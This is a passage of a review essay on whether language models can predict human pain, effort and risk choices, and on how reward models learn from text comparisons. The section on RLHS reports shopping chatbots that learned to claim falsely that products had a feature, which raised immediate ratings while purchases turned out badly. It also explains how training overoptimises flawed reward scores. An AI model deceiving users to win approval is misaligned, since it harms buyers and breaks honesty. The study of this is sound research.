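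Human readers can also agree closely with one another and still miss what a person feels. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), two expert raters read 187 interview transcripts and estimated the severity of each person's post-traumatic stress disorder symptoms. Their reliability was .96, but their estimates correlated at only .44 with the severity that people reported themselves. GPT-5 did reliably better than the experts, and the best combination of models reached .57, so the transcripts must have contained information that the experts had not used. This may not carry over to pain, but it shows that models can be more accurate than human readers.

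Clinicians who see the patient have more information than text provides, but they still make systematic errors. Young and Matthews describe a study in which half of the White medical students and junior doctors sampled held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who held such beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower. In a group of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 60% of women and 67% of men received a painkiller.

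Clinicians' notes are therefore a biased source to learn from. An early audit found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients' pain differently depending on race and gender, whereas Young and Matthews found little sign of this in newer models. A model that reproduced doctors' ratings exactly would also reproduce their errors, so agreeing with doctors is a different goal from agreeing with patients. Zhang, Wilson and colleagues (2026) have published a plan, *Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives*, for using language models to find pain severity in medical notes, which may provide more evidence.

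Information about the person does not necessarily improve a model's predictions either. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each participant's age, gender and family situation, and in another version added their attitudes to matters such as hardship and risk. Neither version meaningfully improved the model's predictions of that person's choices. Knowing how someone feels at the moment might help more in predicting pain, but the study did not test that.

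### Measuring effort

Researchers usually measure how hard an activity feels with the Borg scale of perceived exertion, which runs from 6 to 20. In the version reproduced in *Sensorless model-based tension control for a cable-driven exosuit* (2024), 6 means no exertion, 11 is light, 13 somewhat hard, 15 hard, 17 very hard and 20 maximal. Gunnar Borg chose this range so that ten times the rating would roughly equal a healthy adult's heart rate, with 13 corresponding to about 130 beats per minute. Triantafyllopoulos, Gebhard and colleagues (2023) note that heart rate does not always match how hard runners feel they are working, and tried to predict Borg ratings from the sound of runners' speech instead.

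Effort has one big advantage over pain for a model that learns from text, because public tables list how much energy activities take. *Testing compliance to WHO guidelines for physical activity in Flanders* describes a list of 821 activities measured in METs, where 1 MET is the energy cost of sitting quietly. Ironing takes 1.8 METs and vacuuming takes 3.3. A model could therefore rank many activities by average effort without descriptions of how tired people felt.

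Energy use is still only a rough guide to how hard an activity feels. *Assessment of Physical Activity and Energy Expenditure* notes that the energy an activity actually uses varies with body mass, age, sex and surroundings. In *MyMove* (2022), older adults labelled their own activities by effort, and their labels did not match the standard intensity levels, especially for moderate and strenuous activities.

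Formulas based on force can do better for simple movements. *Log2Motion* (2026), which simulates how people move when they use a touchscreen, relies on an equation for how long an arm muscle can keep up a given force:

endurance in seconds = 1236.5 / (percentage of maximum force − 15)^0.618 − 72.5

This gives about two minutes at 35% of maximum force and a little under one minute at 55%. The paper reports that effort calculated this way correlates strongly with ratings on a shorter version of Borg's scale.

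Judgments of difficulty may also depend on what could go wrong. *Explaining intuitive difficulty judgments by modeling physical effort and risk* (2019) modelled people's average judgments of physical tasks as

difficulty = a + b × E × (1 − R) + c × E × R

where E is the physical work in joules and R is the probability that represents the risk. If a is 0, b is 1 and c is 3, a task that takes 10 joules has a difficulty of 10 with no risk and 20 with a risk of .5. A language model could in principle make similar estimates from a description that gives weights and distances.

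There is very little direct evidence for or against the claim that language models are bad at judging bodily effort. No published study seems to have asked a model to predict Borg ratings for described activities and compared its answers with people's. The ratings of how words relate to the legs or arms don't measure effort. The closest text-based work is *Signatures of Fatigue*, which used language models to extract emotional tone and keywords from endurance athletes' comments on their training. Emotional tone is a poor measure of exertion, because an athlete can be delighted with an exhausting race.

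### Deciding whether effort is worth it

Effort discounting is the tendency to value a reward less when it takes more work to get. One common formula is

V = R − k × E²

Here V is what the option is worth to the person, R is the reward, E is the effort as a share of the person's maximum strength, and k is how much the person dislikes effort. Because E is squared, each extra bit of effort lowers V by more than the last.

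Suppose someone can lift a light box for £1 or a heavy one for more. The light box takes 5% of their strength and the heavy one 35%, so the squared efforts are .0025 and .1225. The heavy box is worth more to them if its reward exceeds £1 + .12k, where k is the weight they give to squared effort. A person whose k is 20 will lift it for anything above £3.40, while someone whose k is 40 wants more than £5.80. If a model assumes a k of 20 for the second person, it will wrongly predict that they will accept £4 or £5, even though it correctly predicts that they dislike heavy lifting and like money.

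In *Biomechanics do not predict perceptual and cognitive consequences of force augmentation*, Molina-Sanchez, Missiroli and colleagues (2026) gave 32 healthy volunteers a real choice of this kind. Each volunteer wore an exosuit, a soft robotic garment that helps bend the elbows, in two sessions at least 15 days apart, one with the motors on and one with them off. Half had the motors on first.

In the choice task, volunteers could lift either a 1.33 kg box for £1 or one set to 35% of their maximum strength for £3 to £7. They did this 60 times and rated their fatigue from 0 to 100 after each lift, while sensors on the skin recorded muscle activity. With the motors on, their muscles worked less and, as one would expect, they felt less tired, by about 5 points at the start and 1.6 at the end.

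For individual lifts, muscle activity did not predict how much more tired the person felt afterwards once the researchers accounted for the weight of the box. Heavier boxes did predict more fatigue, with an increase of about 0.19 points per kilogram. This analysis had muscle data for only 21 people, so it could have missed a small effect.

The effect of the motors on choices also depended on the order of the sessions. Among people who had the motors on in their first session, the share of heavy boxes they chose stayed steady over the session with the motors on and fell with them off. Among people who started with the motors off, the motors made no reliable difference to how choices changed over the session. Both groups had less muscle activity and less fatigue with the motors on. People avoided the heavy box more when their muscles had done more work and when they felt more tired, but these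 two measures did not fully explain the effect of the motors.

A text-based model would lack the muscle recordings, but the study suggests that this may not be its main limitation. The weight of the box predicted changes in fatigue better than the sensors did, and the size of the reward strongly affected the choices. Both are easy to state in text. A written description is much more likely to leave out how tired the person already is and whether they first learned the task with help. Nobody appears to have given a language model the same choices with and without those details, which would show how much of its error comes from missing information and how much from weighing the effort wrongly.

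## Risk described and risk lived through

In the lifting experiment, volunteers learned how tiring the heavy box was by lifting it. People learn about many dangers the same way. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) contrasts risks that are described to people, as in a weather forecast or a medicine leaflet, with risks that people usually judge from their own past experience alone, such as those of crossing a busy street or not backing up a hard drive.

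People who read the odds of a rare event tend to give it more weight than its probability justifies, while people who learn the odds by trying tend to give it less. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap, and it can lead to very different choices. A text-trained model has learned about risk only through descriptions, so one might expect it to predict the choices of people who read the odds better than those of people who learned by trying.

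### Why experience hides rare events

Part of the gap is arithmetic. Suppose people have a 5% chance of falling each time they use some icy steps. About 60% of those who use the steps ten times (.95^10) will never fall there. The other 40% will fall at least once, and on average they will fall on 12.5% of their trips. The group's average fall rate is still 5%, but most members, judging from their own experience, will underestimate the risk.

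Researchers dispute whether this sampling error explains the whole gap. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue against an earlier paper by Fox and Hadar that it does not. An experiment by Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, supports their view. In it, 110 people each chose between the same two options 100 times and saw after every round what both options had given. In one version, the safe option always gave 0 points. The risky option gained 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points per round.

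Almost everyone sees the big loss several times over 100 rounds, but people still took the risky option 71% of the time and were underweighting the loss even in the last 20 rounds. When the rare event was a gain of 10 and the usual result a loss of 1, the risky option became the better one, but people chose it only 28% of the time.

The likely reason is that people look for patterns and rely on a few past rounds that seem similar to the present one. If a loss has a 10% chance, five rounds will contain no loss 59% of the time. People's choices in the experiment fit this explanation. They were most willing to take the risky option three rounds after losing 10 points on it, then became more cautious, as if another loss were due. Oddly, people who had just played safe were also more likely to switch to the risky option after a surprising loss, with 58% switching after seeing it lose 10 points,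 compared with 48% after seeing it win 1.

### The same gambles as odds and as a written history

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, looked for a similar gap in 20 language models and 360 people. They used three pairs of gambles, each in a version with gains and a version with losses. One pair offered an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500, and another a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4. Participants saw either the odds or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from those odds. The researchers compared every choice with the option that had the higher expected payoff, which in the first example is the 80% chance, worth 4,000 on average.

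The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose much like the payoff maximiser, with correlations of .86 to 1. Their choices hardly changed with the order of the options or with whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses, and among the leading models, switching from odds to histories had only a moderate effect. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 correlated with the payoff maximiser at less than .5, were sensitive to order and wording, and changed their choices considerably when given histories. Comparisons between related open models suggest that the difference comes from training in mathematical reasoning.

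Neither group's choices were much like people's. The highest correlation between a leading model's choices and people's was .42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Histories also moved people's choices closer to the payoff maximiser's and the models' choices further away.

To describe the choices, Ge and colleagues fitted a formula from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. It turns a probability p into the weight that p carries in a decision:

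w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability, and when γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight. For people, γ was .79 with stated odds, which gives a 10% chance a weight of about 15%, and .92 with histories, which gives it about 12%. Learning by trying usually leads people to underweight small probabilities, but the histories only reduced the overweighting. These estimates are rough because they rest on three pairs of gambles, and another version of the formula gave a γ of only .13 for people who read the odds.

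A written history is still a description, because the reader sees all the outcomes at once and can count them without having to wait for them, remember them or suffer the bad ones. The researcher also decides how long the record is, whereas a person who has fallen on the steps may stop using them. Sampling error is the only cause of the gap that a history clearly reproduces. For example, if an event has a 10% chance of happening each time, a list of 20 outcomes will not include it about 12% of the time.

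### How models gamble

Horowitz and Plonsky came closer to real experience by having GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash play the same 100 rounds as the human participants, with the results of each round sent as text. On average, the models' choices resembled people's. When Gemini received the full record before every choice, it took the risky option with the rare loss 74% of the time, compared with 71% for people.

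However, the models mostly picked whichever option had given more points in the previous round. Across the four tasks, this rule matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and how it received the record, but only 67% of people's. After a loss of 10 points, the models avoided the risky option for one round and then went back to it, with no sign of the delayed caution that people showed. The averages alone do not reveal these differences. Both models are small and old by current standards, so newer ones may keep better track of the record.

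Models can also exaggerate people's tendency to take more risk to avoid a loss than to make an equivalent gain. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026), models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the wording described losses. Among 198 students, the difference was 19 points for decisions made after reading little or no extra information. The comparison is loose because the students always saw the gain scenarios first, but Ge and colleagues also found that the wording influenced conversational models considerably more than it influenced people.

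Payne (2025) argues in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* that models pick up this tendency from the language of particular situations. In a story about a championship game, five models chose the biggest gamble 86% of the time when the team was losing and 1% of the time when the score was tied. The effect reversed in a story about changing careers and disappeared with purely mathematical descriptions. The championship result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the losing team was 15 points behind with two minutes left, which gives a coach good reason to gamble however the situation is worded.

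People also adjust their bets to the odds more than models do. In one task from *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), players bet points on the colour of the box that hid a coin. People bet about a quarter of their points when the boxes were split 6 to 4 between the two colours, and much more when they were split 9 to 1. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini bet around 90% regardless of the split.

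In all these experiments the models made their own choices, and nobody asked them to predict what people would choose. An economist who never buys lottery tickets can still predict that other people will, and a model that maximises its own payoff might also be able to predict choices it wouldn't make itself.

### Predicting what people will choose

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, did ask for predictions. They used transport surveys from four cities in which people had chosen between lotteries for money. GPT-4o and o1-mini received each person's city, age, gender, education and income, and answered in that person's place. The researchers then estimated caution with the formula

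U(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

where U(x) is what an amount x is worth to the person. An r of 0 means that only the expected payoff matters, and a higher r means more caution.

| City | People's r | GPT-4o's prediction | o1-mini's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | .42 | 1.39 | .64 |
| Hong Kong | .77 | 1.62 | .51 |
| Dhaka | .31 | .83 | .80 |
| Nanjing | .13 | .36 | .23 |

One of the Sydney lotteries gave an even chance of 20 or 0.5, an average of 10.25. For a typical participant, with an r of .42, the lottery is worth as much as a certain 7.3. With o1-mini's r of .64 it is worth 5.6, and with GPT-4o's 1.39 only 1.7. GPT-4o would therefore predict that a typical participant would choose a certain 4 over the lottery, when that person would turn down a certain 6.

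The models were too cautious in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was o1-mini in Hong Kong, although the paper's summary describes both models as more cautious than people. The prompts told the models to pay particular attention to expected payoffs, which should have made them less cautious, so their wording probably doesn't explain the error. Asking in Chinese made the predictions worse. For Nanjing, GPT-4o's r rose from .36 to .95, further from the true value of .13.

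Models predicted people's choices much better when the lotteries contained no numbers and the researchers trained the models on human choices. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, used 1,000 pairs of lotteries that a language model had described in words. In one pair, the first option paid 1 for certain, and the second paid 5 with a probability of .23 and 2 otherwise. The second always pays more, but the language model described it as suited to risk-takers and the first as attractive for its consistency, so a reader who saw only the descriptions could sensibly choose either.

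About 31 people chose between the options in each pair. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 900 pairs, along with some numerical gambles, and had it predict the share of people choosing each option in the other 100. It was off by about 10 percentage points on a typical pair (an average squared error of .0110) and identified the majority's choice 88% of the time. A program built on features from BEAST, a successful behavioural theory of risky choice, had an average squared error of .0395 and identified the majority's choice 73% of the time.

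Where opinion was fairly divided, roughly half of GPT-4o's remaining error was noise in the human answers. With 31 people per pair, chance alone produces a squared error of .005 to .008 on such pairs, and GPT-4o's was .0128.

BEAST needs payoffs and probabilities, and here it had only what a language model could extract from vague sentences, so this result doesn't show that the theory is wrong about risk. When people saw the actual numbers, a program combining BEAST with machine learning did slightly better than GPT-4o, with an error of .0094 against .0104. GPT-4o was better at predicting how people react to wording, which one would expect a model to learn from text.

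### Dread and judged danger

Standing near the edge of a roof can be frightening in a way that losing points in a gamble is not. In 2001, George Loewenstein and colleagues proposed the risk-as-feelings account, which holds that people respond to risk partly through the feelings they have while deciding. People may work out how likely and how serious an accident is, but their fear depends more on how vivid and close the danger seems than on its probability. When their fear conflicts with their assessment of the risk, they often act on the fear. Someone on the glass floor of a tower may be sure that the glass will hold and still be unable to step forward.

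*SRL Proxemics* (2026) studied robotic limbs that work close to a person's body. Participants perceived the most risk when a limb moved into the space near their body, not while it was doing its task. Their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rose at the same point. Someone describing the scene in writing might well mention the task and leave out the approach.

Ratings of danger may also reflect feelings. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that earlier research consistently found that people see useful technologies as safer and risky ones as less useful. Usefulness doesn't make a technology safe, so how much people like a technology overall may be influencing both ratings.

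The largest set of such ratings comes from *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024). In that study, 1,506 people rated how risky or safe 1,004 things are, such as vaccination and nuclear energy. Another 2,360 people rated the same things on nine scales, including how much dread they cause, how deadly they are and how controllable they are. One combined dimension, made up largely of dread and deadliness, correlated at .82 with judged risk. This fits the idea that dread affects judged risk, but people may instead dread things because they already consider them dangerous.

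Text predicts these ratings well. Hussain and colleagues trained a simple program to predict risk ratings from word embeddings and tested it on words it had not seen. The embeddings explained 72% of the variance (a correlation of .85), compared with 82% for the nine human scales. The risk ratings had a reliability of .995, so almost all of the unexplained 28% is real variation that the program failed to predict.

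Some of that information seems to be in people's heads but harder to find in text. Embeddings made from word associations (the words people think of when they see another word) explained 75%, even though they were trained on 100,000 times less data. Combining the two kinds of embeddings raised the figure to 79%. Bhatia had earlier used word statistics in *Predicting Risk Perception* (2019) to predict ratings of hazards that the program had not been trained on. Aka and Bhatia did something similar for illnesses in *Machine Learning Models for Predicting, Understanding, and Influencing Health Perception*, combining explanations from healthcare websites with survey data.

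These programs all learned from human ratings, so their success shows that text contains the information, but it doesn't show that a chat model will give accurate ratings when asked. They also predict averages, mostly for single words or short names. One rating for "ladder" covers both a stepladder in a kitchen and an icy ladder against a roof. *Learning to Assess Danger from Movies for Cooperative Escape Planning* (2022) found that simple programs predicted danger less accurately from keywords than other programs did from pictures, and attributed this to how little a single word conveys.

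The closest test for traffic used pictures. *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test* compared a model's risk ratings of 210 road scenes with those of about 650 people per scene. Repeating and rewording the question made the model's ratings more accurate, and so did adding information about the objects in each picture. We can infer little from this about text alone, since anyone describing the same road in writing would already have selected what matters.

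### Willingness to face a danger

Predicting how dangerous people consider something is different from predicting whether they will do it. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) makes this distinction for models' own decisions. It measures how a model's actions depend on the risk it perceives, so that a model that misjudges a risk isn't mistaken for one that accepts it.

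The same distinction matters for people. Suppose a roofer and an accountant both rate the danger of climbing onto a particular roof at 3 out of 10. The roofer goes up. The accountant is afraid of heights and pays someone £100 to do it, though he might climb up himself if water were pouring through the ceiling. A model could predict both danger ratings perfectly and still be unable to predict who will climb. For that, it would need information about the roofer's skill, the accountant's fear, the leak, and anything unusual about their physical state that day.

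A model's own attitude to risk can't replace information about people's willingness to take risks. *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* (2024) gave models a questionnaire that included recreational and health risks, and their scores were fairly stable. But models can't be injured, and their scores don't predict which people will go climbing. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) adjusted the activations of a version of Gemma 2 based on its choices between gambles. This also changed how risky the model rated real-world events, so judged risk and willingness to take risks may not be separate in that model.

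Writers prefer unusual events to ordinary ones, which could also mislead models about everyday dangers. Someone who crosses a street every day learns mostly from uneventful crossings, while a model reads mostly about the accidents, so it might expect people to be more careful than they are. The excessive caution in the four-city survey fits this explanation, but the survey used lotteries for money, and developers' efforts to make models give safe advice could also have caused the caution.

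Nobody seems to have tested this on physical danger. Horowitz and Plonsky noted in 2025 that researchers had not yet asked models to predict people's choices even in repeated gambles with feedback. A proper test would have people rate the danger of something like a climbing wall, say whether they would climb it, and then decide at the foot of the wall. A model would predict all three responses from a written description, with and without details of each person's experience and fear of heights. Comparing its errors across the three would show whether it misjudges the danger or what people do about it.

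## What reward models learn from described preferences

Developers train a reward model to score outputs, using human or AI comparisons of written answers. They then use the scores to train another model. If the reward model underestimates how dangerous or tiring a climb is, the chatbot trained on its scores may learn to recommend that climb.

### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the process in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict them. Then they have the language model write new answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

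To supply a preference, a judge reads two answers to the same request and picks one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and a formula turns the two scores into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance of being picked, and a lead of 2 points gives it 88%. After each comparison, the training program raises the score of the answer the judge picked and lowers the other one. The lower the probability the formula gave that choice, the bigger the adjustment. If A leads by 1 point and the judge picks B, the program moves the scores almost three times as far as if the judge had picked A. Over many thousands of comparisons, the predicted shares approach the real ones.

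A reward model trained on described preferences learns how readers judge text. That is enough when the text itself is what people want. Someone who asks for an explanation of mortgages benefits from reading a clear answer, and a judge who reads the same answer gets the same benefit. Lambert describes this kind of training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Even here, the training has flaws. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) notes that reward models tend to give higher scores to longer and more heavily formatted answers.

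A judge can tell whether an exercise plan for a bad back is clear and polite, but the person with the bad back has to do the exercises. The judge's choice between two such plans is a described preference. If neither plan mentions how tiring it is, the judge may not consider tiredness, much as models leave out feelings when nobody asks about them.

### What happens when a model halves the pain

As in the hill walk example, halving a drawback can reverse a choice. Suppose a patient values each of two exercise plans as its benefit minus its pain. Plan A comes to 5 − 4 = 1 and plan B to 3 − 1 = 2, so by the formula the patient will choose A with a probability of .27. A reward model that gets the benefits right but halves both pains, keeping their order, scores A at 5 − 2 = 3 and B at 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so it predicts that the patient will choose A with a probability of .62.

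In this example, the preference reverses once the model underestimates pain by more than a third. Overestimating what the pain is weighed against can have the same effect. Models' moral ratings tend to be too extreme, so a reward model might, for example, give a trivial lie too much weight against a lot of pain.

Training makes such an error worse because it pushes the language model toward whatever scores highest. Suppose the model can recommend plans of any intensity, and a plan's pain is benefit² / 10.

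| Benefit | Pain | Value to the patient | Score with pain halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The best plan for the patient has a benefit of 5, but the reward model gives its highest score to the plan with a benefit of 10, which is worth no more to the patient than doing nothing. If developers had tested the reward model only on plans with benefits up to 5, it would have ranked every pair correctly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, notes more generally that training can concentrate on answers whose scores are much too high, even when the learned reward is accurate on average over the comparisons people made.

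Developers usually penalise the language model for drifting far from its earlier version. In the ideal case, the probability of an answer after training is proportional to

probability before training × exp(β × score)

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the model was equally likely to recommend plans A and B before training, scores of 3 and 2.5 with a β of 1 make it recommend A 62% of the time. With a β of 10, it recommends A more than 99% of the time. A strong penalty therefore limits the harm from a wrong score, but it also limits what the model can learn from correct ones.

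A reward model could end up giving pain half the weight it should because its judges underestimate pain, because it averages over people who feel pain differently, or because it inherits the error from the language model it started as. Each of these causes needs a different remedy.

### The judge's forecast

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a choice, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels while it happens. In its hypothetical example, a patient with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They therefore have the same decision utility, but the faulty one has much lower experienced utility.

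Comparisons of text can reveal decision utility at best. A judge who has not lived through the outcomes has to predict them, and research on training from preferences has found signs that people do this. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people judge an unfinished attempt partly by how they expect it to turn out. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affected which behaviour they preferred. For example, a short route that demands great skill looks good to a judge who assumes the agent has that skill.

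Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how badly training can go wrong when it relies on such forecasts. They trained shopping chatbots on two kinds of feedback, both from a language model acting as the judge. In one version, the judge rated a conversation as soon as it ended. In the other, the judge first saw a simulation of how the purchase turned out.

Then 200 people shopped for items with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. They had to ask a chatbot about the feature because they could not check it themselves. After deciding whether to buy, they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item had the feature, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

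| Feedback used in training | First rating | Second rating | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer one chatbot over the other. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback did worse because that training encourages it to claim falsely that products have the feature. In a separate experiment with a reward model, satisfaction kept rising during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero.

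This is good evidence that flattering text can make a judge's forecast less accurate, but it is weaker evidence about feelings, because the researchers assigned the 8K requirement and nobody took a television home and watched it. The buyers' forecasts were wrong because they lacked a fact, and supplying it corrected them.

Forecasts of feelings can be wrong even when the judge has all the facts. Psychologists call one such problem the hot–cold empathy gap. People who are calm, fed and rested tend to underestimate how much pain, hunger or exhaustion will affect them, and people in those states underestimate how differently they will feel once the state has passed. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin note that the pleasure of eating normally drops to zero or below if someone keeps eating when full. A judge comparing two dinner plans straight after lunch may therefore choose differently from a hungry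 one.

Attention can also affect how distressing a sensation is. Read and Loewenstein (1999) describe experiments by Leventhal and colleagues in which people put their fingers in ice-cold water. Those who concentrated on the sensation found it less distressing than those who concentrated on something else. Many readers would probably guess the opposite, and a description of the water's temperature would not help them guess correctly.

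### Remembering pain and reading about it

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people judge an experience correctly once they have had it. In the short trial, each of 32 male students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. The students rated their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. Their ratings at 60 seconds were about the same in both trials (8.44 and 8.34). During the extra 30 seconds, the ratings fell by an average of 2.65, but most students still found the water unpleasant.

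When the students had to choose a trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one. In a replication without the discomfort scale, 24 of 37 did. Most students could tell afterwards which trial had lasted longer, but they seem to have judged each trial mainly by its worst moment and its end.

People make the same mistake when they read about someone else's pain, which is closer to what judges do for a reward model. The paper describes an earlier study in which people read lists of discomfort ratings, supposedly given by another person every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The extra five minutes of discomfort raise the total of the ratings from 15 to 19 but lower the average of the worst and last ratings from 8 to 6. Combinations of the worst and last ratings explained 94% of the variance in people's judgments, and duration explained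 only another 3%.

A reward model trained on such comparisons would learn that making a painful treatment slightly longer improves it, provided the ending is mild. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the developers want. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe a study of 682 colonoscopy patients in which doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after half of the procedures. The patients who had the extra minute remembered the procedure as less bad. A better memory is arguably worth a minute of mild discomfort, but the students in the cold-water experiment had not weighed this trade-off. The researchers doubt that those who chose the long trial would have turned down the chance to stop after 60 seconds and take a dry towel.

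### One score for people who differ

The comparison formula gives each answer a single score for everyone. If 73% of judges pick A over B, the reward model scores A about 1 point higher. That result could come from judges who all slightly prefer A and sometimes choose B by accident, or from a group in which 73% love A and 27% hate it. The difference may not matter for a clear explanation, but it does for a spicy soup or a painful treatment, where much of the variation in judgments is private.

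Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show how comparisons can lead to a poor choice even when every judge is right. Their example concerns three requests that a model cannot tell apart, but it works equally well with three people. Suppose three patients would get these amounts of relief from three treatments:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total relief | Comparisons won |
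|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Exercise | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 3 |
| Massage | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Each patient compares every pair of treatments. Tablets win the most comparisons because Ann and Ben slightly prefer them to exercise. Exercise would give the most relief in total, but it is nobody's first choice. Earlier research showed that standard training from human feedback is equivalent to counting wins this way, a voting rule known as the Borda count. So if a model has to give all three patients the same advice, it will recommend tablets.

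Zhao and colleagues also prove more generally that for any model and any method of training it on comparisons alone, there is some goal for which the outcome falls far short of the best possible, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The shortfall can grow with the square root of the number of strategies the model can choose from. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how far ordinary chatbots fall short.

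One objection is that comparisons contain some information about size. If judges make more accidental choices when two options are close, a split of 73 to 27 indicates a smaller difference than one of 98 to 2. Zhao and colleagues considered judges who err in roughly this way and found that the problem remains. Disagreement among judges also produces uneven splits, and a reward model given only the totals cannot distinguish it from indecision.

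Graded scores would have revealed the advantage of exercise in the table, which is why Zhao and colleagues recommend collecting scores from people. But one person's 3 can be another's 7.5, the same problem described earlier for pain. Comparisons avoid this problem because they don't use numbers.

### Values from the base model

Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model, so it has tendencies before it sees any comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models that other developers had built from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

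Reward models built from Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about agency, such as "success" and "skills". Those built from Gemma favoured words about communion (closeness to others), such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. Earlier work compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences. The Llama version ranked variations of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma version ranked variations of "Love" highest.

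The researchers found the same difference in the Llama and Gemma models that had never been through preference training. To compare two language models directly, they gave each word the score

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the word's probability in one model and q its probability in the other. If Gemma answers "Freedom" 20% of the time and Llama 60% of the time, the score is .4 × 1.10, or .44. The averaging term stops words that neither model would ever use from dominating the results. When they compared real Gemma and Llama models in this way, "Freedom" came out at the top and "Love" was second from the bottom.

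Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the models narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A pair that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still showed a large gap, possibly because their method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

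This is convincing evidence that training on comparisons does not erase what a reward model starts with, at least for short answers about values. The study did not cover pain, fatigue or taste. Inherited errors about these would probably last even longer, because few comparisons depend on facts such as how tiring a staircase is, and training cannot correct an error that doesn't affect any of the comparisons. But a base model may also contain useful information that its answers don't reflect, as the fine-tuning experiments with sensory ratings suggested, and the right comparisons might teach the reward model to use it.

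### AI judges

Developers often use a language model as the judge because it is cheaper than hiring people. Liang and colleagues cite research in which this worked about as well as human feedback. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the resulting reward model takes on the judge's biases.

An AI judge may be a good substitute for a human when rating an answer's clarity, but using one to rate pain or effort removes a source of information. A human judge who reads about lifting boxes can remember having a sore back, though the memory may be unreliable. An AI judge has only what people have written. If the AI judge and the reward model learned from similar text, they may also share the same errors. Adding more AI judges would not help much, because different models can make the same mistakes. For example, 21 model configurations all chose wrongly on the same 25 pairs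 of smells.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested how well models can label moral examples without human labels. They gave four base models unlabelled statements and searched for true or false labels that did not contradict one another, each of which the model could easily predict from the others. On a collection of everyday moral judgments, these labels agreed with human ones at least 81% of the time. For three of the four models, training on the model's own labels worked slightly better than training on human labels.

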